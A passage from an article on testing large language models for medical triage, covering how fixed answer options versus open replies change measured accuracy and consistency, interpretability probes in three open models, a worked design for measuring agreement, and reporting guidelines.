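The symptoms-only DKA vignette shows how the open replies came to count as errors. The models typically wrote that this looked like DKA and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had told the adjudicators to score the main recommendation and disregard the conditions attached to it. The main recommendation was to be seen that day, but the scale has no same-day level. The adjudicators often labelled it C (within 24 to 48 hours), which counted as under-triage. All 48 under-triage labels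 for open replies to the patients' messages were C rather than a less urgent level.

When the same patient's message required a letter as the answer, the models chose D, the hospital option, in all 12 runs. They had to choose without knowing the result of a home test that might have changed the advice. D matches the benchmark's correct answer but leaves out this possibility. The open reply includes it, but that information is lost when an adjudicator reduces the reply to C.

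Replies of this kind were common. The keyword search mentioned earlier covered 720 open replies to patients' messages. Of these, 60% contained such conditions, 37% asked the patient at least one direct question, and 9% asked for a measurement before deciding.

On the four emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 replies (71%) were conditional. The rate was 60% when the researchers kept the original wording and removed only the answer options and related instructions, so the patient-style wording did not cause the conditional replies. Gemini 3 Flash asked a question in 52% of its replies, and Claude Opus did so in 17%. These percentages are approximate because they come from a keyword search, which can miss conditions or count irrelevant ones.

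In a consistency test, conditional answers can be scored as different even when they give the same advice. Suppose two runs both tell the patient to be seen today and to go to hospital if ketones are high, but one mentions the hospital first. An adjudicator might label one reply D and the other C. If the model had to choose a letter instead, it might choose D in both runs. The fixed options would then appear to have made the model more consistent, although its open advice was already consistent.

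Fraile Navarro and colleagues do not consider their open format natural triage either. A real patient could check their glucose and write back, and the model could then revise its advice, but the test scores the model's first reply as its final advice.

### How much depends on the adjudicators

The two adjudicators disagreed on 11.5% of replies. Overall accuracy for the patients' messages was similar with either adjudicator's labels (78.1% or 79.3%) because many of the disagreements cancelled out. They were less likely to cancel out across only four emergency vignettes. For the 24 open replies to the original wording, the under-triage rate was 46% by the first adjudicator's labels and 25% by the second's. With lettered options, the rate was 16.7%, so removing the options appears to raise under-triage by either 29 or 8 percentage points, depending on the adjudicator.

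A clinician who could not see the adjudicators' labels reviewed a small sample chosen to include many hard replies, then reviewed the 15 most disputed again. On all 15, the clinician read the recommendation the same way as at least one adjudicator, but the clinician's own choice of care level fell within the benchmark's accepted range on fewer than half. Of 23 sampled replies, the clinician rated 20 as safe, including two that counted as under-triage on the emergency vignettes.

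The benchmark's answers may therefore be part of the problem, especially for asthma. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose D because raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and a reduced peak flow (a measure of how fast someone can breathe out) point to approaching respiratory failure. That is a good reason when the case includes those measurements, but the symptoms-only version omits them and keeps the same label. It describes a patient who can speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the clinician did not think D was the only defensible answer. This is one clinician's opinion of a few replies, against three physicians who worked from guidelines, so it casts doubt on the label but doesn't show that it is wrong.

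The symptoms-only DKA vignette leaves out the glucose reading, which a person with known type 1 diabetes would usually have at hand. Advising a real patient to check it first is sensible, but the benchmark scores that advice as wrong.

### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

Open answers scored 6.4 points higher than the restrictive format in the first study and 3.1 points lower in the second. Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons.

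The first study's cases were sparse, and one of its patient-style wordings deliberately left out measurements, while the second study kept every fact. The second study also changed fewer things at once. The first removed both the answer options and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the patient's message), so either change could have produced the gain.

The third reason, which the researchers consider the most important, is adjudication. An adjudicator has to reduce an open reply to one of four levels, and conditional answers lose the most. This explains the second study well but the reversal less convincingly, because adjudicators also scored the open replies in the first study, where those replies did better. The direction of the effect probably depends on the content of the cases. In the first study's asthma case, all the open replies recommended emergency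 care, so adjudicators had little to interpret. In the second study's symptoms-only asthma vignette, none of the 12 open replies to the patient's message recommended it.

In the title of an earlier version of the paper, the researchers attributed triage failure to the evaluation format, "not model capability". In the October 2026 version, they changed this to "not only model capability" and withdrew the general claim that natural interaction fixes triage failure.

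### Format sensitivity, not consistency

The second study measures format sensitivity. It ran each model on each vignette twice in three formats and once in the fourth, then pooled the runs in its results, which can hide how consistent each model was. With the original prompt, four of the 12 responses to the symptoms-only asthma vignette (two from each of six models) recommended emergency care. Those four could have come from two models in both runs, which would make all six models consistent, or from four models in one run each, which would make four of the six inconsistent.

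Two runs would be enough for a rough comparison, since 60 vignettes and six models give 360 pairs per format. The researchers have released the raw outputs, so others could do the calculation. But the 11.5% disagreement between adjudicators would affect the result for open replies, and one of the four formats has no second run.

The comparison between formats also has limits. Under the original prompt, the models give an explanation and a confidence figure, while in the version with the patient's message they may give only a letter, so some of the difference between those two may come from the explanation. The researchers also point out that each format draws a new reply from the model. The gap between a letter and an open answer therefore combines a change in the advice with a change in how it is scored, the same two effects that the arithmetic in an earlier section separates. The researchers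 reached the six models through programming interfaces, so their results do not apply directly to ChatGPT Health.

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to this reanalysis. They defended the fixed format earlier, during peer review.

### Inside three open models

Results like these don't show whether a list of options changes how a model reads the case or only how it turns its reading into an answer. To find out, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues examined three models whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They used the same 60 vignettes, with random sampling switched off. Each patient's message was identical in both formats, but in one format the instruction to choose a letter followed the message.

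The third column in the table below comes from the shuffling test described earlier, which gave each vignette 23 new assignments of letters to options.

| Model | Letter | Letter, labels shuffled | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 78.9% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 72.8% | 68.3% |

Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, did better when it didn't have to answer with a letter. The other two did better with letters, although the difference for Qwen3-8B could easily be chance. Shuffling the options almost eliminated the difference for Gemma 3 4B. In the original order, it often chose B (see a doctor in the next few weeks) when the right answer was C, but its open replies to those cases nearly always recommended C.

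The models followed an option's content rather than its position, keeping the same recommendation in 64% to 83% of the shuffled prompts. In the smallest model, the original letter assignment seems to have interfered with a recommendation it otherwise favoured. Shuffling changed little for the two larger models, so something else must explain their gap.

#### Reading urgency from the model's activity

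A model produces a pattern of internal activity at each token it processes. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity whether emergency care was among the correct answers. They scored it by how often it ranked a randomly chosen emergency case above a non-emergency one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested it during the patient's message and again at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer.

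| Model | During the message: letter / open | Before the answer: letter / open |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.49 |

The classifier could detect urgency from the patient's message almost perfectly in both formats. The formats were largely bound to match, because these models process text from left to right, so an instruction that comes after the message cannot change how they process the message. The result shows that the urgency information is present, but this test could hardly have revealed distortion caused by the answer options.

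The researchers also broke the activity down into thousands of *features*, recurring patterns that each tend to respond to a particular kind of content. In each model they picked three that respond to medical text. These features peaked within the patient's message in nearly every case, but they were inactive in all 60 cases at the point where the model chooses its letter.

Another tool, available only for Gemma 3 12B, describes the model's internal activity in words. At the end of the patient's message, all the descriptions were mainly about medicine, but just before the answer letter they were all mainly about a quiz with lettered answers, with medicine as a secondary subject. In both Gemma models, more than 91% of the measured direct influence on the choice of letter came from features that were most active on the answer instructions.

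This fits the idea that the format has its effect when the model selects an answer, but the argument has gaps. Urgency became harder to read by about as much before an open reply as before a letter, so that loss alone cannot explain why the formats differ. An open reply may recover because the model can draw on the patient's message again with each new token, whereas a letter takes a single step, but the researchers did not test this. Medical information may also still reach the choice of letter, because features other than the three inactive ones may represent it.

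When the researchers suppressed the features most closely tied to the format in Gemma 3 4B, or pushed the model's activity towards the open format, at most two of the 60 answer letters changed. The suppression removed only about 0.4% of the activity on average, so this result is weak evidence about whether those features affect the answers. The researchers plan to copy the activity at the decision point from one format into the other and see whether the answer changes to match, which would be a more direct test of cause.

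Conditional answers explain little of the gap in these smaller models. The adjudicators scored the open replies again with a fifth label for answers that commit to no single level. They agreed on that label for four of Gemma 3 12B's replies, two of Qwen3-8B's and none of Gemma 3 4B's. In one of its four, Gemma 3 12B gave three levels of urgency for three ranges of blood pressure and asked for the patient's reading. The 60% figure for the larger commercial models uses a looser definition, which also counts replies that recommend one level and add a condition for a more urgent one. Comparing these results therefore cannot show whether larger models give conditional advice more often.

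## How to design and report a test that shows the effect of the options

The triage researchers gave models the same cases with and without answer options, but the difference they found in the results reflected both a change in the advice and a change in how it was scored. A tester can largely separate these two effects by scoring the open answers twice, once in detail and once using only the categories in the list of options.

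### Start with the intended use

If a hospital's software will use the model to fill in a form with fixed fields, the test should use fixed options and copy the form's options, order and instructions exactly. An open question would measure variation that users never see. If clinicians or patients will type questions and read the replies, only an open test shows how much the advice they receive varies. A system that writes a reply and also stores an urgency code needs both kinds of test.

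Labels may be unstable even when they are the intended output. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports repeated runs on 14 commercial deployments that had to give fixed labels. Twelve changed at least one label, ten of them within a single day. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 judged five times whether a document met a requirement about testing glucose meters. In two runs, it cited different studies in the document and gave opposite labels, and in the other three it answered "Cannot determine".

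Some variation is legitimate, because several treatments may be defensible. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a 2025 study in which Landon, Savage and colleagues asked six models to make four difficult hospital decisions, five times each. The researchers expected recommendations to differ between models, since six doctors would probably disagree. They were more surprised that the same model often gave different recommendations for an identical prompt.

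To allow for this, clinicians can write down before the test which treatments they would defend for each case. The tester then reports how often pairs of runs agree and how many runs fall outside the defensible treatments. A model that alternates between two good treatments will show low agreement, but its runs will stay within the defensible treatments. That is less dangerous than alternating between a good treatment and a bad one, but a patient who asks only once will still not learn that there was an alternative.

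### The design, step by step

1. Use the same cases in both formats, since different questions may differ in difficulty.
2. Make the two prompts identical except for the list. Both should allow the same amount of reasoning and end with one recommendation. Otherwise the comparison also measures the effect of writing an explanation.
3. Write at least two wordings of the question and use each one with and without the list. Two clinicians should confirm that the wordings ask the same thing.
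4. Run every combination several times in fresh sessions, with the same model version and settings. Mix the two formats in random order, so that an unannounced update to the model affects both.
5. Save every reply in full. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends this because a tester can then score the replies again if the original scoring method turns out to work badly with one of the prompts.
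6. Have an adjudicator sort the open replies into detailed categories. Then convert these into the list's categories with a fixed table, written before the test, which also has an entry for replies that fit no option.

*Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, a 2024 review, found that 63 of 89 evaluations by medical professionals (71%) included no repeated runs. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) points out that a single run can show whether a model was right, but not whether it is consistent.

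Varying the wording separately gives a second kind of result. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) scored repeatability and reproducibility, as the disaster triage study did, but their higher scores mean more consistency. They ran each of five prompts, which asked for different styles of diagnostic reasoning, 100 times per case. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with accuracy.

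Lowering the temperature does not replace testing several prompt wordings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a statistical tutorial for researchers who use models to rate language learners, notes that a low temperature makes runs more alike but does not reduce differences between prompts. It recommends six to ten wordings, because using only four gives a very uncertain estimate of the variation between prompts.

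If the order of the options changes between runs, any effect of order will lower agreement only in the fixed-options format. Running each order at least twice per case, as recommended earlier, shows how large that effect is.

### Three figures for agreement

The design produces three figures for raw agreement:

- **A** is agreement between open answers sorted in detail, for example by drug regimen.
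- **B** is agreement between the same open answers after conversion to the list's categories.
- **C** is agreement between the answers that the model chose from the list.

B minus A measures coarsening. The conversion table only merges categories, so B can never be lower than A. For the invented patient described earlier, agreement was 0.30, 0.54 and 0.82, so coarsening was 24 points.

C minus B combines the effect of asking with a list and the effect of adjudicator error, which usually lowers B. To check for the second effect, the same adjudicator can also sort the explanations from the fixed-options replies, with the chosen labels deleted. If agreement among these sorted explanations is well below C, part of the gap between B and C probably comes from scoring.

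Adjudicator error also affects B minus A, though less. If the adjudicator confuses two drug regimens, A usually falls, but B stays the same because both regimens are counted as "chemotherapy".

### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 40 invented patients with pancreatic cancer and the seven-option list from the section on writing options. Running each patient ten times in every combination of two formats and two wordings takes 40 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 1,600 calls. Half of these calls return open replies for the adjudicator to sort.

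The cases follow only four patterns, to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows them for the first wording. "6–4" means that six runs gave one answer and four gave another. The number in brackets is the share of the 45 pairs of runs that agree.

| Cases | Open, in detail | Open, converted to the list | Chosen from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 (1.00) | 10 (1.00) | 10 (1.00) |
| 10 | 6–4 (0.47) | 10 (1.00) | 10 (1.00) |
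| 12 | 5–3–2 (0.31) | 8–2 (0.64) | 10 (1.00) |
| 3 | 10 (1.00) | 10 (1.00) | 6–4 (0.47) |

In the ten cases in the second row, the open replies differed only in the drug regimen before a planned operation, and the list has one option for both regimens. In the next 12 cases, two of the ten open replies recommended an immediate operation, but the model never chose that option from the list.

In the last three cases, every open reply recommended chemotherapy and a new scan before deciding about surgery. In the conversion table, this counts as "Chemotherapy, with an operation planned if the cancer does not progress". When choosing from the list, the model sometimes picked that option and sometimes "Chemotherapy, with no operation planned".

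Averaging over the 40 cases gives A, B and C. For example, A is (18 × 1 + 10 × 0.467 + 12 × 0.311) / 40 = 0.66. The results below include 95% intervals. With the second wording, the same four patterns occurred in 16, 10, 8 and 6 cases.

| Figure | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| A: open, in detail | 0.66 (0.56 to 0.76) | 0.73 (0.63 to 0.82) |
| B: open, converted to the list | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.94) | 0.93 (0.88 to 0.97) |
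| C: chosen from the list | 0.96 (0.91 to 1.00) | 0.92 (0.85 to 0.97) |
| B − A: coarsening | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.30) | 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27) |
| C − B: asking with a list | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.14) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.07) |

The effect of coarsening is clear with both wordings, but the effect of asking with a list is unclear and changes direction between them. For the second wording, the average effect of the list is near zero, but the list removed disagreement in eight cases and created it in six.

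Adjudicator error could also explain some of the 7 points in the first wording. Suppose clinicians find that the adjudicator put 2% of open replies (eight of 400) into the wrong listed category. If those eight were the dissenting replies in four of the 12 cases with an 8–2 split, correcting them would make the four cases unanimous, raise B from 0.89 to 0.93 and remove about half of the gap.

A justified conclusion might read:

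> In 40 cases, pairs of open answers agreed 66% of the time with the first wording and 73% with the second. Sorting the same answers into the list's categories raised agreement by 23 percentage points with the first wording and 20 with the second. When the model chose from the list instead, agreement changed by a further +7 points with the first wording (95% interval −1 to 14) and −1 point with the second (−9 to 7), including any effect of scoring errors. These results do not establish whether the list makes this model more or less consistent.

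The results would not justify saying "The model is 96% consistent", because that leaves out the list and the wording, or "The list has no effect", because the first interval includes gains of up to 14 points.

### Why 400 runs are not 400 cases

Each figure in the example comes from 400 runs but only 40 patients. Repeating runs on one patient gives a more precise estimate of how the model answers for that patient, but doesn't show how it would answer for others. If the model always gave the same answer for the same patient, the 400 runs would provide no more information than running each patient once.

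A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that a set of runs is worth when estimating a simple percentage, such as accuracy:

effective number = total runs / (1 + (runs per case − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike the runs on one case are, from 0 (no more alike than runs on different cases) to 1 (identical). With ten runs per case and ρ = 0.7, 400 runs give as much information as single runs on about 55 cases (400 / 7.3).

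To get valid intervals, the tester resamples whole cases. A program draws 40 cases at random from the original 40, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the runs of each drawn case, in both formats, and recalculates A, B, C and the differences. It repeats the draw and the calculations several thousand times, then reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each quantity.

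Resampling single runs would ignore the differences between patients and inflate agreement, because some runs would appear more than once and a run always agrees with its own copy. In ten runs drawn this way, a tenth of the pairs are copies on average, so an agreement of 0.66 would rise to about 0.69.

Extra cases usually help more than extra runs. Doubling the number of cases narrows an interval by about 29%. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of models that write code, repeated runs could narrow the intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Treating all runs as independent misstated the uncertainty by a factor of about two. The paper recommends a pilot with two or three runs per problem to find out how much repetition would help.

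Two runs are enough for an unbiased but noisy estimate of agreement. The 800 calls per format in the example could therefore cover ten wordings with two runs each instead of two wordings with ten runs each. This would give much more information about wording but less about any one patient's mix of answers.

### Three categories and a wide range of kappas

The number of options alone does not determine how consistent a model looks. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, used the same three categories throughout: emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. They gave ten OpenAI models 45 real symptom descriptions from a website where people ask doctors questions. Each model received each description ten times with each of three prompts, for a total of 13,500 replies.

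The default prompt asked only for the category. The "recognition-primed" prompt first had the model compare the case with typical ones and imagine carrying out its advice. The "data-frame" prompt had the model interpret the case and then question that interpretation. Fleiss' kappa across the ten runs ranged from 0.620 to 0.963.

| Model | Default | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
|---|---|---|---|
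| GPT-4.1 | 0.963 | 0.777 | 0.658 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.895 | 0.644 | 0.620 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.926 | 0.742 | 0.775 |
| o3 | 0.706 | 0.675 | 0.807 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.839 |

Some models' consistency changed a lot between prompts, although Kopka and Feufel describe variability as similar across the prompts and the median kappas are close (0.766, 0.717 and 0.751). Four of the five models without built-in reasoning became less consistent with both longer prompts. Four of the five reasoning models became more consistent with the data-frame prompt.

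GPT-4.1 answered less consistently with the recognition-primed prompt than with the default prompt, but its overall accuracy rose from 64.4% to 72.7%. It recommended self-care in 44% of runs on the 13 self-care cases, up from none with the default prompt. Its near-perfect kappa with the default prompt came partly from never choosing self-care.

The study cannot show which part of the prompt made the difference, because the longer prompts both changed the instructions and required a written analysis before the answer. A fourth prompt that asked for an analysis without naming a method would have helped to separate these effects. The study also included no open-ended question, so the effect of the three fixed categories remains unknown.

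Counting repeated runs as separate cases can make an accuracy interval too narrow. For GPT-4o with the default prompt, Kopka and Feufel report 65.3% accuracy with an interval of 60.8% to 69.6%, which is what 450 independent cases would give. Using the model's kappa of 0.708 as a rough stand-in for ρ, the 450 runs carry about as much information as 61 independent cases, and the interval widens to roughly 53% to 77%. The published interval is reasonable for these 45 cases, but too narrow for a claim about other patients. Kopka and Feufel's main comparison of prompts did account for the repeated use of each case.

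### Cheaper designs

A tester who cannot sort 800 open replies has several alternatives. The numbers below assume the same 40 cases and one wording.

| Design | Open replies | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open pilot, two runs per case | 80 | Options that are missing, too broad or overlapping | A precise estimate of the list's effect |
| Open arm on 10 random cases, ten runs each | 100 | A large gap between A, B and C | Small and moderate effects |
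| Open answer first, then a choice from the list | 400 | Consistency of advice written before the model sees the list | C, and so the effect of asking with a list |

The open pilot recommended earlier for finding gaps in the list cannot replace an open arm, because the tester will usually change the list based on the pilot's results.

Running an open arm on a subsample is the easiest way to estimate all three figures. With a quarter of the cases, the intervals are about twice as wide, so the interval for C minus B in the example would run from about −8 to 22 points. The tester must draw the subsample at random, since choosing the most difficult or interesting cases would exaggerate the variation.

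A tester can ask the model an open question first, then show it the list of options in the same session and ask it to pick the one closest to its answer. The options cannot have prompted the first answer, and a program can read the second. However, the model may change its answer after seeing the list, or match its answer to the wrong option. Clinicians should therefore check a sample of the paired answers, and the tester should keep the free text, because the chosen options alone do not show differences in detail.

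If even the subsample is too expensive, the tester can still publish the fixed-options result as agreement on the listed categories, without claiming anything about open advice.

### What the reporting guidelines require

Medical journals often ask authors to follow a reporting guideline, a checklist of what a paper must disclose. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items and 50 subitems, including the intended use, the settings, the prompt design, the output before and after processing, and the qualifications of the people who judge replies and how closely they agree.

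TRIPOD-LLM counts multiple-choice answering as classification, so its item on measures of output quality "such as consistency", which covers long answers and summaries, does not apply. Another item, on how the text was generated, mentions consistency of outputs "as relevant". A paper could therefore follow the guideline without reporting repeated runs of a fixed-options test. Gallifant and colleagues stress that the guideline covers reporting and does not prescribe how to evaluate a model.

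*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, which covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Authors must provide their prompts and all the replies, disclose whether each prompt had its own chat session, and explain the sample size. They must also describe "any evaluation of reproducibility", but they don't have to carry one out. The paper includes the number of independent responses in its description of sample size, so authors should also give the number of cases.

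MI-CLEAR-LLM is the most specific guideline for repeated runs. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) updated it in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*. It calls for researchers to report the temperature, the number of attempts, how they combined several replies, an analysis of reliability across attempts, and prompts that a reader can copy and run. Park and colleagues cite a radiology study in which replacing "Calculate" with "Determine" in one instruction changed the output substantially.

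None of the three checklists includes an item on comparing answer formats or requires authors to explain how they chose the options, though the published prompt would show what the options were. Newer guidelines can be even narrower. For example, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) covers only summaries of medical texts.

Published studies often omit basic details. The systematic review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* found that only 3 of 31 studies fully reported settings such as temperature, and 23 described the prompt in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

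The report also needs to define "consistency", because studies assess it in different ways. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged language models' health answers. Clinical studies more often checked whether a single reply was consistent with itself, while public health studies more often compared repeated replies.

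### A reporting checklist

A paper that reports consistency with fixed options should include:

1. the intended use, and whether its users will see a label, free text or both
2. the full prompts for every format and wording, with the options in the order shown
3. how the researchers chose the options, and whether they saw any replies first
4. the model's version, the means of access, the dates, the temperature and any other settings
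5. the number of cases, wordings and runs, given separately, and whether each run had a fresh session
6. the number of refusals, unreadable replies and retries in each format, and how the researchers scored them
7. the definition of a match, the table that converts detailed answers to listed ones, and the rules for conditional answers
8. who or what sorted the open replies, and the error rate on a checked sample
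9. A, B and C with both differences, intervals from resampling whole cases, and results for each wording
10. kappa alongside raw agreement, with the share of answers that each option received
11. accuracy, or the share of answers that clinicians would defend, separately from consistency
12. the complete replies, or the reason for withholding them

If the researchers asked no open questions, they can report only C and should state in the paper that the effect of the list is unknown.
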